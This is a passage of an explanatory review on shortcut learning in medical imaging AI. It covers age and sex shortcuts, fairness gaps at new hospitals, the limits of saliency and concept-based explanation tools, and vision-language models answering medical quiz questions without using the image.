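| Balanced | Close to none | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that models with less information about age were fairer, which suggests that age caused the unfairness. The effect was strong in the biased data and absent in the balanced data, as expected if the test works. The biased data also produced the highest AUC, so a developer who looked only at AUC would have preferred the models that relied most on age.

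The experiment also shows why measuring what a model encodes is not enough. Brown and colleagues selected models that revealed age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The average separation was 0.0016 for models trained on balanced data and 0.0384, 24 times as high, for those trained on biased data. Both groups encoded about the same amount of information about age, but only the models trained on biased data had learned to connect it with effusion.

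The test gave different results in two further cases. For enlarged hearts in the CheXpert collection, models that encoded race more strongly were less fair (a correlation of 0.469), and some settings made the model fairer without making it less accurate. For acne in photographs of skin, the model's errors varied greatly with age, and acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. But changing how much age information the model encoded had no significant effect on fairness, so the errors may have another cause, such as too few older acne patients in the training data.

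The acne result is borderline, with a correlation of −0.177 (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues count it as no shortcut, but they do count the similar correlation of −0.224 (p = 0.02) in the original effusion data as a shortcut. They note that the test detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure how much harm it does. Because age is a real risk factor for many diseases, they count a model's use of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate.

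### Corrections that did not carry over to new hospitals

In a much larger comparison, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic traits and six training methods. For each model, the researchers measured how well its internal features predicted a trait, and its "fairness gap". The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model makes the more dangerous error of calling a sick patient healthy. Between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100, the gap was as large as 30%.

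Models that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.81 for age and enlarged hearts, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs. These results are compatible with the finding that encoding is a poor guide to fairness, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same data, so the link between trait and disease stayed the same. Brown and colleagues found no relationship when they compared models trained on datasets with different links, though encoding and unfairness did rise together within their biased dataset.

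A gap between groups can have causes other than a shortcut, such as a difference in disease severity. The correlations are better evidence because each one compares models tested on the same patients, so a difference in severity cannot by itself explain why some models have larger gaps than others.

Yang and colleagues also tested methods for closing the gaps. GroupDRO concentrates training on the group the model does worst on, and DANN penalises features that reveal a patient's group. These methods worked at the hospital that supplied the training data. An ordinary model for enlarged hearts had a 20% gap between the youngest and oldest groups, and the corrected models closed it with about the same AUC.

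The correction had a drawback. Among models that identified healthy films, those with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps, meaning that the actual risk at a given predicted risk differed more between groups. For age, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85.

The researchers then tested the models on five other collections of X-rays. Models that were more accurate on their original collection were also more accurate on the others, but fairer models did not reliably stay fairer. In five of 16 combinations of disease and trait, models that were fairer on the original collection tended to be less fair on the others, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. One model for identifying healthy films, trained on CheXpert, treated men and women almost equally there. On MIMIC-CXR, its rate of labeling sick patients as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points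 for women and 0.8 for men. Tests on CheXpert alone would not have revealed this gap, because it appeared only when the new films affected women more than men.

Yang and colleagues compared rules for choosing a model without data from the new hospital, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, disease and trait. On average, choosing the model that encoded the least about the trait led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. DANN, which removes such information, also did best among the training methods. A model that encodes a trait does not necessarily use it, but reducing the encoding seems a sensible precaution when the trait should not affect the diagnosis. The precaution would be wrong for breast cancer, where sex is a real cause of the difference in risk.

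Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, says in Trafton, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients and train their own models when they have enough data. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require an external test of such products.

More recently, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) tries to find where in the image the trait matters. It compares the model under examination with two others, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the trait, using saliency maps to rank the image regions by their importance to each model. If the examined model's ranking resembles the trait predictor's more than the balanced model's ranking can explain, the examined model may be relying on the trait.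 The researchers tested this with sex as the trait, on chest X-rays for effusion and brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. The measure changed with how strongly sex and disease were linked in the training data.

This evidence is correlational, and two models can depend on the same region for different reasons. A sex predictor might use the breast tissue that overlies the lower lungs, while a good effusion model uses the same region to detect fluid. Comparison with the balanced model should account for much of this overlap, but only if the balanced model doesn't use the shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML*, the 2026 toolkit, combines several kinds of shortcut test, which is reasonable because each has weaknesses. Its review of earlier work also notes that traces of a trait may remain in a model's internal numbers after some methods are used to remove them.

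### Blurring mammograms for radiologists and networks

All these tests concern recorded traits. Researchers can also look for differences without naming a trait beforehand, by degrading an image and comparing how this affects human readers and networks. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues did this with mammograms in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2020; published in a journal in 2022).

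They blurred 720 breast screening exams at nine levels, from no blur to severe. Ten radiologists read every exam once each, at a randomly chosen level, and judged whether each breast contained a cancer. Five networks read every exam at every level. The radiologists could not do the same, because someone who had already seen the sharp version would remember it. To compare the two groups, the researchers therefore fitted a formula for the probability that a reader reports cancer:

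P(cancer reported) = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The term b depends on the type of lesion, μ on the exam, and ν on the reader's habits with that type of lesion. The term γ is the effect of a given level of blur on that type of lesion. If γ is 0, the blur makes no difference, and if it is −1, the odds of reporting cancer fall to about 37% of their value without blur.

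For microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can indicate cancer, blurring made both radiologists and the networks worse at telling cancers from other exams. Radiologists got steadily worse as mild blur increased, then levelled off. The networks tolerated mild blur but kept getting worse as it became severe. The two groups evidently used different fine details.

The difference was larger for soft tissue lesions, which include masses and distortions of breast tissue. Blurring had almost no effect on radiologists, while the networks became less confident and less accurate. Radiologists and networks seemed to respond to blur in much the same way until Makino and colleagues analyzed the two types of lesion separately.

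A network might fail on blurred images only because it was not trained on any, so the researchers trained new networks on blurred mammograms. These separated soft tissue cancers from other exams about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images, so fine detail was not necessary for detecting these cancers. For microcalcifications, some of the drop in performance remained, especially with severe blur, because the blur had removed necessary information.

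Next, seven radiologists marked up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image from 120 exams. The researchers blurred only the marked regions, the rest of the image, or the whole image. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the rest of the image hurt the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. For microcalcifications, the networks used fine detail both inside and outside the marked regions.

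Makino and colleagues call the detail that networks use for soft tissue lesions "spurious" because radiologists can do without it, but a sign can be informative even if doctors ignore it and rely on another. They explain the difference by saying that networks rely on a lesion's borders and radiologists on its bright interior. If so, the border is a real part of the lesion, though dense breast tissue can hide it. But the explanation fits poorly with the finding that much of the detail lay outside the marked regions, which should usually include the border. The data included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, too few to settle the matter.

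For microcalcifications, the researchers are more cautious and say that the unfamiliar detail could be either a false cue or a new sign of disease. The experiment shows that the model and radiologists use different cues, but it cannot establish which of the two this detail is. The comparison is also not perfectly even, because radiologists cannot be retrained on blurred mammograms. The journal version of *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* addresses the objection that radiologists might not have noticed the mildest blur. Three of the eight levels fell below 0.4 millimetres, the point at which earlier work found blur to be visible, but the conclusions hold without them.

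### A knee model trained on patients' pain

The best case for keeping a model that uses unfamiliar cues comes from knee arthritis. Radiologists grade its severity from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, developed in the 1950s using white British patients. The grade is only loosely related to pain, since many people with a low grade are in pain and many with visible damage have little or none. Black patients in the United States also report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage in the knee that the grade leaves out.

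In January 2021, a team of computer scientists, economists and public health researchers published a test of these explanations. They used knee X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had arthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a network to predict the pain each patient reported rather than the radiologists' grade. Pain was scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295.

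They then fitted the equation

pain score = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × severity

where b is the difference in pain that remains between Black patients and others whose knees look equally severe. They measured severity once by the radiologists' grade and once by the network's prediction.

| Severity measure held constant | Remaining racial gap, in points | Share of gap explained |
|---|---|---|
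| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% |

The network also explained more of the gap in pain than the grade did, both between richer and poorer patients (32% compared with 16%) and between patients with and without a college degree (30% compared with 8%).

The training label made this possible, because a network trained to match the grade can imitate radiologists perfectly and still miss whatever the scale omits. The same would be true of a model that has to grade the knee through named concepts such as joint space narrowing. Experts base their lists of findings on the patients they have seen and their purposes at the time, so even an accurate list may be incomplete.

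The grade measures arthritis and was never meant to predict pain, so the comparison may be unfair. The researchers partly addressed this by also using 18 other features that radiologists had scored, including bone spurs and cysts. Together with the grade, these accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. But the predictions were just as strongly related to pain after the researchers allowed for all 19 measures, which suggests that the network also used information the radiologists had not scored. In the patients who also had MRI scans, the network's prediction from the X-ray explained 20% of the variation in pain, compared with 16% for the radiologists' MRI and X-ray findings combined.

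This check is limited because radiologists had scored most of the extra features only in people who developed visible arthritis in at least one knee, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. Some of what looks new may therefore be mild versions of familiar findings that nobody had recorded.

A more serious worry is that the network might recognise race. If it had learned that Black patients report more pain, it could predict more pain for them whatever their knees looked like, and this would seem to explain part of the racial gap. Its predictions remained strongly related to pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education. It also predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients and among other patients separately. So the network was not only recognising race, but this does not rule out that recognising race contributed to the 43%.

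In another experiment, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. That fifth therefore cannot come from a learned link between race and pain. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The additional share might come from signs that are more common or more visible in Black patients' knees, or partly from race itself.

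The difference could affect treatment, because doctors are more likely to offer a knee replacement to patients with a high grade. If they used the network's prediction instead of the grade, and the same number of knees counted as severe, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. This estimate comes from a simulation, and nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit. The network accounted for 16% of the variation in pain and the grade for 10%, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

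### Telling a proxy from a new sign

A cue that no doctor would name may be either a sign of the disease itself or a proxy for a trait such as age. Researchers can find out which by comparing patients who share the trait, testing the model at new sites and looking for a biological explanation.

Comparing patients of the same age can remove medically relevant information along with the effect of age. Thin bone is a sign of old age, but it also makes fractures more likely, so a model that detects it would look worse after matching. A model can also do well in tests at new sites by using a proxy that works everywhere. A biological explanation is the most convincing evidence and the hardest to obtain. Researchers have to identify the feature, measure it in some other way and show how the disease produces it.

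| Model | Trait held fixed | New sites | Biological explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, training data skewed by sex | Large loss of accuracy | Not tested | None sought |
| Effusion, original NIH data | Age had a small effect on fairness | Not tested | None sought |
| Breast cancer, fine detail outside suspicious regions | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |
| Knee pain | Still predicts pain within racial and income groups | Still beats the grade at sites left out of training | Feature unknown |

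The knee model has passed more of these tests than the others. Its predictions were still related to pain after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, body mass index, previous injury and recruitment site, although the relationship weakened by about a fifth. When they trained the model at four of the study's five sites and tested it at the fifth, it explained 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. This is lower than the original 43%. All five sites followed the same imaging protocol, so this test was easier than one at a new hospital would be.

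Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose predicted score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. Their arthritis grade also tended to worsen slightly more. This is the pattern one would expect if the network had detected real damage early, although a fixed trait such as race could produce some of it.

The researchers could not identify the feature the network was using. They covered parts of the X-ray in turn and found that the prediction depended mostly on the joint space and the area around it, which is where a radiologist would look. Comparing MRI scans, or tissue removed during surgery, from patients with the same grade but very different predictions might reveal the feature. A trial could also offer surgery to patients with severe pain, a low grade and a high predicted severity, and measure whether their pain eases. That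 would show whether the prediction is useful for choosing treatment, even if nobody had yet identified the feature.

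## How well explanation tools find the cue

The researchers who trained the knee model could show which part of the X-ray its predictions depended on, but not what the network had detected there. Several kinds of explanation tool are meant to show this. Some draw saliency maps, some measure how a model responds to a concept the user names, and others edit the image until the model's answer changes. Developers use these tools to check models for shortcuts, so it matters whether the tools find the shortcuts that exist.

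### Planting a cue to create an answer key

Nobody can tell for certain whether an explanation of an ordinary model is correct. If a saliency map of a hip X-ray highlights the edge of the bone, the model may depend on that edge, or the map may be misleading. Researchers get around this by planting an artificial cue in the training images. If the trained model depends on the cue, a correct explanation must include it.

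Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand X-rays, which the model had to sort into five stages of growth, and with knee X-rays, which it had to grade for arthritis. For the hands, the design has five steps:

1. Choose a cue. The researchers used a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background.
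2. Add the cue to the training films of one class, children who have not reached puberty, and leave the other classes alone.
3. Train one network on the altered films and another on the originals.
4. Check that the first network relies on the cue. Take clean films that it places in some other class, add the cue, and count how many switch to "pre-puberty". The researchers called a network reliant if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did so for any of the cues.
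5. Produce explanations from both networks, for films with and without the cue, and compare them.

The fourth step is essential. Without it, a map that ignored the tag might simply be correct.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

Adebayo and colleagues tested four ways of drawing saliency maps, all based on how steeply the output changes with each pixel. They compared the maps using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. These are not detection rates, because they don't say how often a person would notice the cue. The results for the tag were as follows, with hands first and knees second:

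| Method | Reliant model's map compared with the tag alone | Sound model's map compared with the tag alone | Maps of the two models compared, films without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.42 | 0.37 / 0.32 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.47 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.75 / 0.66 |

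When the film contained the tag, the maps tended to highlight it both for the model that relied on the tag and for the model that ignored it. With SmoothGrad on knee films, the scores were 0.49 and 0.48, respectively. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

A user who has never thought about tags may look only at films without them. On those films, Guided Backpropagation produced fairly similar maps for the model that relied on tags and the sound model, so nothing would seem wrong. The other methods' maps differed more, but a user with only one model can't make that comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the film. When the cue was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed that the model relied on it, even on films that contained the blur.

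The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures a model's response to a concept. The user collects images that show the concept, and a simple classifier finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates them from other images. TCAV then measures how the score for a class changes along that direction. When the researchers tested for the cues by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the reliant model and the sound one. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the maps, but users have to think of a cue before they can test for it.

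A third kind of tool ranks the training images by their influence on a particular answer. If the user submits a film with a tag, more of the top-ranked training films have tags too. Again, this helps only a user who already suspects the tags and chooses a tagged film.

In another test, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, used these tools to judge a dog-breed classifier. They rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been warned about spurious cues, the median rating for the model that relied on a spurious cue was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three tools, so the explanations made them more hesitant but did not lead them to reject it. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Specialists reading X-rays might do better,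 since they know what an X-ray should show.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports more hopeful results on the same question. In its experiments, explanations often contained substantial information about a network's dependence on a planted cue, but people usually could not see it. Statistical analysis of many maps might therefore detect this dependence even when people looking at the maps one by one do not.

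### Planted cues in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) judged two methods more favourably in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart on films from CheXpert. The planted cue was a hospital tag in a lower corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanting band that hid part of the bottom of the film. It appeared in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the diseased films and in none of the healthy ones. The test films had the same proportions, so AUC rose with the share of diseased films carrying the cue, to almost 1 at 100%.

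The researchers scored each explanation by its *confounder sensitivity*:

sensitivity = (cue pixels among the map's top 10%) / (all cue pixels)

If a tag covers 500 pixels and 400 of them are among the 10% of the film's pixels ranked highest on the map, the score is 0.8. A random map would score about 0.1. The researchers counted only films whose diagnosis flipped when they added the cue, because those are the only films where it is certain that the model used it. A second measure checked whether the map also changed when the diagnosis flipped.

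SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on these measures. SHAP estimates how much each patch of the image contributes to the answer. It did extremely well on tags but struggled with the bright lines, probably because a small tag fits inside a patch and a long line does not. Attri-Net is a network that first draws a map for each disease and then computes its diagnosis from those maps. It had the most even results, and in the examples with bright lines, only Attri-Net highlighted them in a way a person could interpret. But it is a way of building a new model, so it can't explain an existing one. Methods based on slopes did poorly. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the cue, which fits the false alarms on hand and knee X-rays.

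The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues scored maps only on films that contained the cue, and used the cue's exact location, so their score measures whether a map would show the cue to someone who knows where to look. Adebayo and colleagues asked what a user would find without knowing where to look, and did not test SHAP. Sun and colleagues did not test their maps on people, but name this as a next step.

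### Cues without a place of their own

A saliency map shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their properties matter. That is enough to identify a tag in the corner, but not scanner noise, contrast or blur, which affect every part of the film. Zech and colleagues' network, for example, could identify a hospital from most individual regions of an X-ray. A correct map of such a cue would be about equally bright all over, and a viewer could easily mistake it for an uninformative one.

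Confounder sensitivity measures the share of a cue's pixels that fall in the top 10% of an explanation map. If the cue covers the whole film, as scanner noise does, no map can score above 0.1, which is also what a random map scores. Tests of this kind therefore cannot distinguish a perfect explanation of scanner noise from a random map.

Cues that overlap the lesion are also hard to tell apart on a map. The darkness of a mole, its pigment pattern, the number of colours in it and the camera's colour cast all occupy the same pixels. A model that uses the pigment pattern, as a dermatologist would, and a model that uses the colour cast can both produce a map that highlights the mole. A developer who checks only whether the map highlights the right area would pass both models.

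### Comparing maps across a whole test set

OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, compares models statistically instead of relying on the inspection of single saliency maps. It compares the model being examined with a model trained on balanced data and a model that predicts the suspected trait, here the patient's sex. For each of the three models, OSCAR divides the saliency map of every test film into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank across the test set. This removes much of the noise in individual maps.

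OSCAR then removes whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain, and correlates what is left. If t is the examined model, s the sex predictor and b the balanced model, this *partial correlation* is

r = (r_ts − r_tb × r_sb) / √[(1 − r_tb²)(1 − r_sb²)]

where r_ts is the ordinary correlation between the rankings of t and s, and so on. Suppose r_tb is 0.5 and r_sb is 0.4. If r_ts is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.76, which suggests a shortcut. If r_ts is 0.2, it is exactly 0, because the balanced model accounts for all the resemblance.

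Achara and colleagues trained an effusion model on 10,000 chest X-rays. In all but 50, the patients with effusion were women and those without it were men. The partial correlation was 0.90–0.92 for one type of network and 0.76–0.80 for another. It was 0.89 on brain scans with a similar link between sex and Alzheimer's disease. As the researchers raised the share of X-rays that broke the pattern to 40%, the correlation fell towards zero.

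Sex could still be predicted from the models' internal numbers after training on balanced data. For the first type of network, the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.924 in the most skewed model to 0.909 in the balanced one. For the other, it fell from 0.877 to 0.758, still well above chance. So testing only whether sex could be predicted from these numbers would not have reliably shown whether a model used it as a cue.

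OSCAR was less successful at showing where the cue was. On X-rays, the regions that contributed to the correlation were scattered across the film. Achara and colleagues suggest that the network may have used the shadow of breast tissue, but warn that this is a human interpretation. They then reduced the weight of the suspicious regions when the model made its predictions, and measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of sex and disease. In a comparison task on photographs of faces, where the cue was concentrated in the lower face, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8% with the first type of network. On chest X-rays, it rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% with that network, and fell slightly with the other, from 34.6% to 33.4%. The partial correlation is good evidence that an X-ray model depends on sex, but suppressing the regions on the map did not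 solve the problem.

The method also requires the user to name a suspected trait, have a label for it on every film, and have enough data to train a balanced model. The images must line up with one another, which chest X-rays roughly do but photographs of moles may not.

### Dermatologists describe what changed

Counterfactual images can show what a model responds to, even when several features share the same pixels. Some of the researchers who had swapped markers on COVID-19 films used such images to audit five skin cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023). The classifiers were a reproduction of an academic model whose developers had called it "dermatologist-level", an early version of a product later approved in Europe, two smartphone apps, and a copy of a competition winner's design.

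For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative network to make two altered versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would label "benign" and one that it would label "malignant". Both had to be realistic and close to the original. Comparing the two altered images is safer than comparing one with the original, because any flaw that the generator always introduces appears in both. The researchers also modified an existing method so that training did not favor changes to features that don't affect the classifier's output.

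Two dermatologists then independently went through thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which image the classifier considered malignant. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma, then listed the differences. The researchers counted how often each feature differed and noted whether it was stronger in the image the classifier considered malignant.

All five classifiers used some of the same cues as dermatologists. Darker pigment was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and nearly always pushed the answer towards melanoma. The exception was the early version of the European product on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. In dermoscopic images, three classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks, which dermatologists treat as a warning sign. *More than skin deep* (2024), a summary from the University of Washington's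 Allen School, also lists a greater number of colours among the shared cues.

Other cues did not match those that experts use. At least one classifier responded to how pink the skin around the lesion was, and at least one to hair. The texture of the surrounding skin also had an effect. A darker photograph with a cooler colour balance changed one classifier's output. Lighting can make skin look pinker, so a patient might get a different answer under a different lamp. Most of these cues would have been hard to separate from the legitimate ones using saliency maps.

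The audit helps to distinguish reasonable errors from worrying ones. According to the Allen School, some benign lesions were predicted to be malignant because they were dark, and a dermatologist would probably have ordered a biopsy too. Errors caused by hair or pink skin are harder to justify. However, the five classifiers did not always match experts. None performed satisfactorily on the one test collection that was new to all of them, so the audit partly explains how mediocre models work.

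The counts do not measure how strongly each cue affects the answer. A generator may tend to make changes that are easy to draw, and DeGrave and colleagues note that dermatologists could miss a subtle change with a large effect. Each pair also tends to differ in several ways. Because the classifier's answer changes, the differences together must matter, but the list does not show which were necessary. Better image generators will not remove this limit. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 study, produced retinal counterfactuals that eye specialists could hardly tell from real scans. Such realism rules out crude editing flaws as the reason the answer changed, but a realistic image can still contain several changes.

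### AI agents sort features into disease and shortcut

Reviewing thousands of images is a lot of work for two dermatologists. In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues gave a similar task to AI agents in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They examined the features inside a chest X-ray model directly, using a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will correspond to something recognisable.

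The researchers returned to the chest drain, using 1,152 training films in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. From 12,288 features, they kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. For each feature, an agent saw the five films on which it was most active, with the active area highlighted, and rated how spurious the feature was from 0 to 10.

One agent was told that drains were the problem and looked for tubes. It scored 24 features at 8 or higher as tubes. The other was told to look for anything that was not evidence of a collapsed lung, with no mention of drains. It scored 38 features at 8 or higher, 18 of which were also on the first agent's list. Besides drains, it picked out electrode leads, printed text and film borders.

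An agent's description is only an opinion about five pictures, so the researchers tested whether acting on it helped. They used the chosen features to find the directions in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to the cue. Then they trained the final classifier again with a penalty for depending on those directions. In the simplest version, where the classifier is a weighted sum with weights w and the cue has a single direction v, the formula is

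loss = diagnostic loss + λ(w · v)²

The product w · v is how much the output changes when the cue becomes stronger, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The internal numbers can still contain information about the drain, but the penalty discourages the classifier from using it. Eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains vary in side and position or because the features included several different cues.

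Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain (each present or absent), was 33.3% after ordinary training. With the penalty, several versions of the method matched or exceeded the 56.0% reached by a classifier trained on films in which drain and disease were unrelated. The improvement is good evidence that the directions included something harmful that the first classifier had used.

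The repaired classifier is still poor, with 56% accuracy in its worst group, little better than chance. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers also needed drain labels, both to balance the 600 films to which the agents' features were applied and to choose the settings by worst-group accuracy. The second agent found the drain without a hint, but a team that had never thought of drains could not have carried out the whole repair this way.

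### From a suspicion to a test

Saliency maps, lists of differences between counterfactual images, feature descriptions and, where a model can produce text, its written reasons can all suggest which cue a model uses. For an unexpected cue, physicians' descriptions of the counterfactual differences and sparse-autoencoder features are more useful, because nobody has to name the cue beforehand and they indicate what it is rather than only where it is in the image. TCAV and OSCAR are useful later, once someone has named a possible cue. A positive result from either strengthens the suspicion, but OSCAR's evidence is a correlation, and TCAV measures the model's response to a direction in its activations that may also represent something else.

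Confirming that a model uses a suspected cue requires changing that cue while holding the rest of the image fixed, as in the marker swaps on COVID-19 films. The planted-cue experiments depend on the same kind of test. Adebayo and colleagues first showed that their networks relied on the tag by adding it to clean films and counting the changed answers, and only then tested whether the explanation tools could find it. A hospital can run the same check for a suspected tag, or for colour balance or blur, which ordinary software can alter across a whole image. Nobody can edit a patient's age or sex as cleanly, so for those cues a matched test set or retraining on balanced data is the better check.

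## Image-and-text models that answer without the image

A classifier that takes only an X-ray has to find all its cues in the image. General models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini also take text, and researchers usually test them with medical questions that come with a scan or photograph. A model can then use the wording of the question and its answer options to reach the answer without using the image.

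### How a question can reveal its answer

A typical question has a short case history, one or more images and a list of possible diagnoses. The model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. The Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), an online quiz for doctors, gives five options per question, so random guessing would score 20%.

The patient's history may contain real evidence. A man of 60 with crushing chest pain may well be having a heart attack, whatever his electrocardiogram (ECG) looks like. Doctors use such evidence too, so using it isn't a shortcut. But if a model can answer from the history alone, the question does not test whether the model can read an ECG.

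A model can sometimes guess the right answer from the options alone. Suppose they are "left pleural effusion", "right pleural effusion", "left pneumothorax" and "rib fracture". If the question writer made wrong options by changing one detail of the right one, the best guess is "left pleural effusion", because it shares words with two of the others. A model may also have memorised the answer, since many medical quizzes have been online for years.

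Training does little to discourage any of this. A model that writes its answers learns from a penalty much like the one for classifiers:

loss = −Σ log p(next word | question, image, earlier words of the answer)

As with classifiers, once a model can use an easy cue to make the right answer likely, the training penalty that remains is too small to push it much towards a harder cue, which here is the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage* that models may learn to ignore the image in this way because they start out with a vast knowledge of text.

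### Removing the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, asked models the same questions with and without the images. They worked at Microsoft Research and used quizzes from NEJM and from another medical journal, JAMA. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Their 2025 preprint (*Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026) gives these percentages of correct answers, with the image first and without it second:

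| Model | NEJM (743 questions) | JAMA (1,141 questions) | NEJM, image needed (175 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 84.8 / 74.9 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 / 66.5 | 80.5 / 78.4 | 58.9 / 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 / 37.3 | 69.9 / 68.9 | 46.3 / 3.4 |

Most models score about the same on the JAMA quiz with or without the images. This is mainly because of the quiz itself, since clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text.

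The 175 selected questions are more revealing, because their text often amounted to little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 still got 66 of them right without the image, when guessing would have produced about 35. If a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/5

By this formula, GPT-5 could answer 58% of the questions with the image and 22% without it. Most of its performance therefore depended on the image, but the text and answer options alone were enough for far more questions than the clinicians had expected.

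GPT-4o's score of 3.4% is well below chance because it usually declined to answer when the image was missing. A medical system ought to do this, but it makes the test harder to interpret. A large drop in score without the image may mean that a model relies on the image to answer, or only that it detects when the image is missing.

The same problem affects *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* by Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025). They replaced the images with blank ones in 60 Italian medical exam questions chosen because they required the image. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 55.3%. They interpret this as the strongest reliance on images among the four models, but also report that the fall came largely from refusals. GPT-5-mini fell from 88.0% to 79.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 82.8% to 77.2%, and Gemini 2.0 from 83.7% to 81.3%, a loss of one or two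 questions.

Researchers have also removed the text and kept the image. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* cites a comparison of six models on 56 brain and spine cases. Their accuracy ranged from 21.5% to 63.1% with images alone, and from 62.5% to 76.8% with images and text. A radiologist would also do worse without a history, so the drop does not prove that the models used a shortcut. An earlier result is harder to explain that way. According to *GPT-4 Vision*, a review of the model's use in radiology, a study based on Japan's radiology board exam found no significant difference between GPT-4 with text only and its successor GPT-4V with text and images.

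### Replacing the wrong answers and the picture

To find out what GPT-5 and the other models were using when they had no image, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options in the 175 questions with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy changed as follows:

| Wrong options replaced | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
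| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to exactly chance, even though the correct answer was still among the options. So the useful information must have been in the original set of options. The right answer may have resembled the wrong ones in a way that identified it, or GPT-5 may have seen the whole set during training.

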